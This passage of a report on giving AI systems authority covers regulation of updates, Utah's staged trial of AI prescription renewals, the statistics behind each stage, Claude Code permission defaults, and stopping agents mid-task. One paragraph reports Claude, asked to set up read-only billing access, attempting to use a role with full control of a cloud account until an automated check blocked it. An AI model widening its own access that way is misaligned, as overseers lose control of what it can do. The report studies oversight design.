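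A company that sells software for finding bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. Its plan could require each new version to find at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The company could not release a version that found 93%. If the company wanted to use the software on children after testing it only on adults, it would need to go back to the FDA.

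The EU's AI Act reaches a similar result by requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the supplier did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's purpose. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes do not count as substantial if the supplier determined them in advance and documented them.

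The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan, whereas under the AI Act the supplier does its own assessment for most listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. The Act does cover changes by customers. For example, an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk recruitment tool takes on the supplier's legal duties for it.

Both methods work best when the supplier can predict what will change. A plan to retrain software that reads scans is easy to write, but a company that replaces the language model inside an agent may not know how the agent's behaviour will change. The tools an agent uses can also change. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. They recommend reassessing whether the existing grant of authority covers the new behaviour, though this can happen only if someone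 notices the change.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

A regulator can give a system a little authority and add more as results come in, instead of approving future versions in advance. Utah is doing this with prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a professional regulator to temporarily waive a state rule for one company. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, which offers online health advice and video visits with doctors.

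The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms that the parties signed in October 2025. Doctronic's software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. Federal law does not technically let software handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

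The software could originally renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The list ranged from vitamin D to apixaban, a blood thinner, and left out controlled substances. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label on the old prescription. The software compares the label with a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

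The system went live in January 2026 with a doctor checking every approval before it reached a pharmacy. Utah has since used the same staged design for other companies, including Legion Health and Nolla Health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes Legion Health's terms. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describe Nolla Health's.

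| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | Prescribe eight acne treatments |
| Doctors review before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | A random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
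| Agreement needed to advance | No minimum in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a fact about the patient, such as a condition that makes a drug unsuitable, that should always send the case to a doctor.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic trial immediately and objecting that it had told them about the agreement only after the fact. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied the next day that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This addressed the immediate danger well, but the board was also worried about what would happen once that review stopped.

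Utah continued the trial under stricter rules. Doctronic originally needed 250 reviewed cases in total before its software could act without waiting for review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company now needs 250 in each group of drugs, as well as the office's approval. The state also removed two drugs from the trial: flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

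Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the disagreements, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate. The software passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought it was overcautious in 31% of them.

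The 97% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had disagreed with the software, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risks at most. It also said the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

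Doctronic was still in the first stage in August, seven months after the launch. The agreement's initial 12-month term ran to October 2026, and the state may extend it twice, by up to a year each time. The slow progress suggests that the stages do constrain the company, since it could not move on just because time had passed.

### How much evidence a further stage needs

Even a perfect score on 250 cases would not show that the software was safe to run unsupervised. If its true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of no errors in 250 decisions is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. A perfect score therefore rules out error rates above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At an error rate of 1.2%, about 120 of every 10,000 renewals would be wrong.

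This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of error-free decisions, so reducing it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions without an error. Legion Health's first test allows up to four disagreements in 250 requests. With four, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 3.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewed cases resemble the later ones. Doctronic's original 250 cases, spread over 192 drugs, would have averaged little more than one per drug, and a clean record might have included no blood thinners. Counting each drug group separately is a clear improvement, but testing for rare dangers takes even more cases. If ten of Nolla's first 100 patients have a hard stop and the software catches all ten, it could still miss as many as 26% of hard stops in the long run.

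Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice only 80% of them, the true error rate could still be about 1.5% even when they find none in 250 cases. Doctors also disagree with each other. In early data from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's software about as often as they agreed with one another. A 98% target may then reward the software, or the reviewers, for going along with the other's answer. A more informative test would have doctors decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation, then follow up the patients.

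No single error rate justifies the next stage for every drug. If the error rate were at its upper limit of 1.2%, the 1,000 patients in Doctronic's second stage might receive about 12 wrong renewals, and some would collect the drug before a doctor looked at the case. That might be tolerable for a hay fever tablet but not for a blood thinner. The signed agreement requires doctors to review all 1,000 cases, but Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the company would check only 10% of them. Even if doctors found no errors in a sample of 100, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, so the result would be weak evidence for relaxing the checks further.

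It also takes longer to detect that a system has got worse when samples are small. If the software handles 2,000 renewals a month and doctors check 5% of them, they check 100. If an update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 2%, there is a 13% chance that the month's sample contains no errors.

An update may also make the earlier evidence irrelevant. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found it overcautious. That would be more convenient for patients, but the extra approvals would be borderline cases that the tested version had passed to a doctor. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after customers have adopted it and the changes get less scrutiny.

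Restarting the count after every small update would take a lot of work. It would take less work to keep a few thousand past cases with known correct answers and run each new version on them before it goes live. The shop could use old refund claims for this, as long as the supplier never trains the agent on them and the shop keeps adding recent frauds. If the new version does worse on any important group of claims, the shop should lower the agent's limit for that group until staff have reviewed more of those claims.

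### Wider authority that nobody decided to give

In Utah, an official has to approve each extension of authority. Elsewhere, people often extend it through a series of clicks. A programmer using Claude Code might let it run one Python script and choose not to be asked again. Depending on the rule this creates, Claude Code may then be able to run any Python script, including ones it writes later.

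By June 2026, 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission requests, according to Anthropic. About half of command-line users had a standing rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. These rules don't expire on their own, so a user who wrote one after months of good results from one model may leave it in place when a different model replaces the first.

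An agent can also widen its own access if the surrounding software allows it. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full control over the company's cloud account. Auto mode, the automated check on Claude Code's actions, blocked the attempt because the role didn't match the request.

A company that supplies an agent can change its permissions for many users at once by changing a default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions in auto mode for subscribers on its individual and team plans who had not chosen another setting. Software now approves most of the actions those users previously had to approve. Anthropic notified them and did not change fixed settings, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on these plans. Enterprise customers had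 to opt in at first, but Anthropic said it planned to change their default too.

The safety case for this change is strong for an average user. The automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 paid testers did. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant requests for approval were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. The change is also convenient because an agent can work for hours without waiting for anyone. Among team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although busy programmers may be more likely to turn it on.

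However, an average can hide the careful user who did read every request and now has to change a setting to keep doing so. The check makes mistakes, and Anthropic makes both the check and the agent it evaluates. A notice on the screen is weak evidence that somebody has decided to delegate more, especially in a small firm where the programmer who dismisses it has no authority to make that decision for the company.

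Manual approval was also a default that Anthropic chose, so few users had deliberately chosen it either. An organisation does better to make the choice itself. Administrators can set one mode for all staff or turn auto mode off, and they could give standing permissions an expiry date so somebody has to renew them after a major update.

### Withdrawing authority from work in progress

Revoking a credential takes a moment, but its effect depends on how far the work has gone. Suppose the woman travelling to Milan withdraws her agent's authority after it has hired a hotel agent. The hotel agent may carry on unless its own permission depends on hers. Zhou and Zhang explain why even a correctly linked chain of permissions can't undo everything:

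| State of the action | What withdrawal can do |
|---|---|
| The agent has not started it | Block it |
| The agent has put it in a queue | Block it, if software checks her permission again before sending |
| The hotel has received the booking | Nothing by itself, because only the hotel can cancel |
| The hotel has received her passport number | Prevent further sharing by her agents, but not recall the number |

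Withdrawing an agent's authority after a booking attempt times out prevents a retry, but someone still has to ask the hotel whether the booking went through. Conventional software often gives every attempt at a request the same identifier, so that the hotel can recognise duplicates. Zhou and Zhang point out, however, that an agent may change its plan after a failure. If it asks for two single rooms instead of the double it first tried to book, the hotel will probably treat this as a new order.

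Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause damage. For example, an agent moving 10,000 customer records to a new database might have deleted a batch from the old one before confirming that the new copy was complete. It is safer if the agent moves records in small batches and confirms each copy before deleting anything, and if a person can stop the work between batches. A person should also be able to stop the agent instantly if it is sending records to the wrong place, since an incomplete database would then be less harmful than letting it continue.

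Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). The comparison is useful because a company can suspend an employee's account without the employee's cooperation. A stop control should likewise cut off the agent's credentials and halt its processes from outside, rather than send the model a request to stop.

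The authorised person also has to be on duty and know what to switch off. Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses by removing code from the wrong servers. Practising on a test system would show whether the people on duty can find the right control, and how much an agent can do before that control takes effect.

### Keeping people able to take over

After an agent stops, someone still has to do its work. Utah's AI office can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, but patients taking blood thinners will still need their prescriptions renewed. If local doctors had come to rely on the software and set aside less time for renewals, withdrawing it suddenly could leave patients without medicine.

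The shop would face the same problem. At eight minutes each, 1,000 refund claims a day require about 17 full-time staff. If the shop has kept only three, they can handle 180 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 820 every day. A manager may then leave a faulty agent running because stopping it seems worse. The shop could prepare by deciding beforehand which claims staff would handle first, arranging temporary help, and keeping a restricted mode in which the agent gathers evidence but cannot pay refunds.

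The remaining staff may also have lost some of their skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people to deal with unusual situations while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs of lost skill among experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

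Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because continuous use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. The shop could ask each staff member to decide 15 claims a week without seeing the agent's estimate. This would take each person about two hours a week, and comparing their decisions with the agent's would help show whether the agent's error rate had changed.
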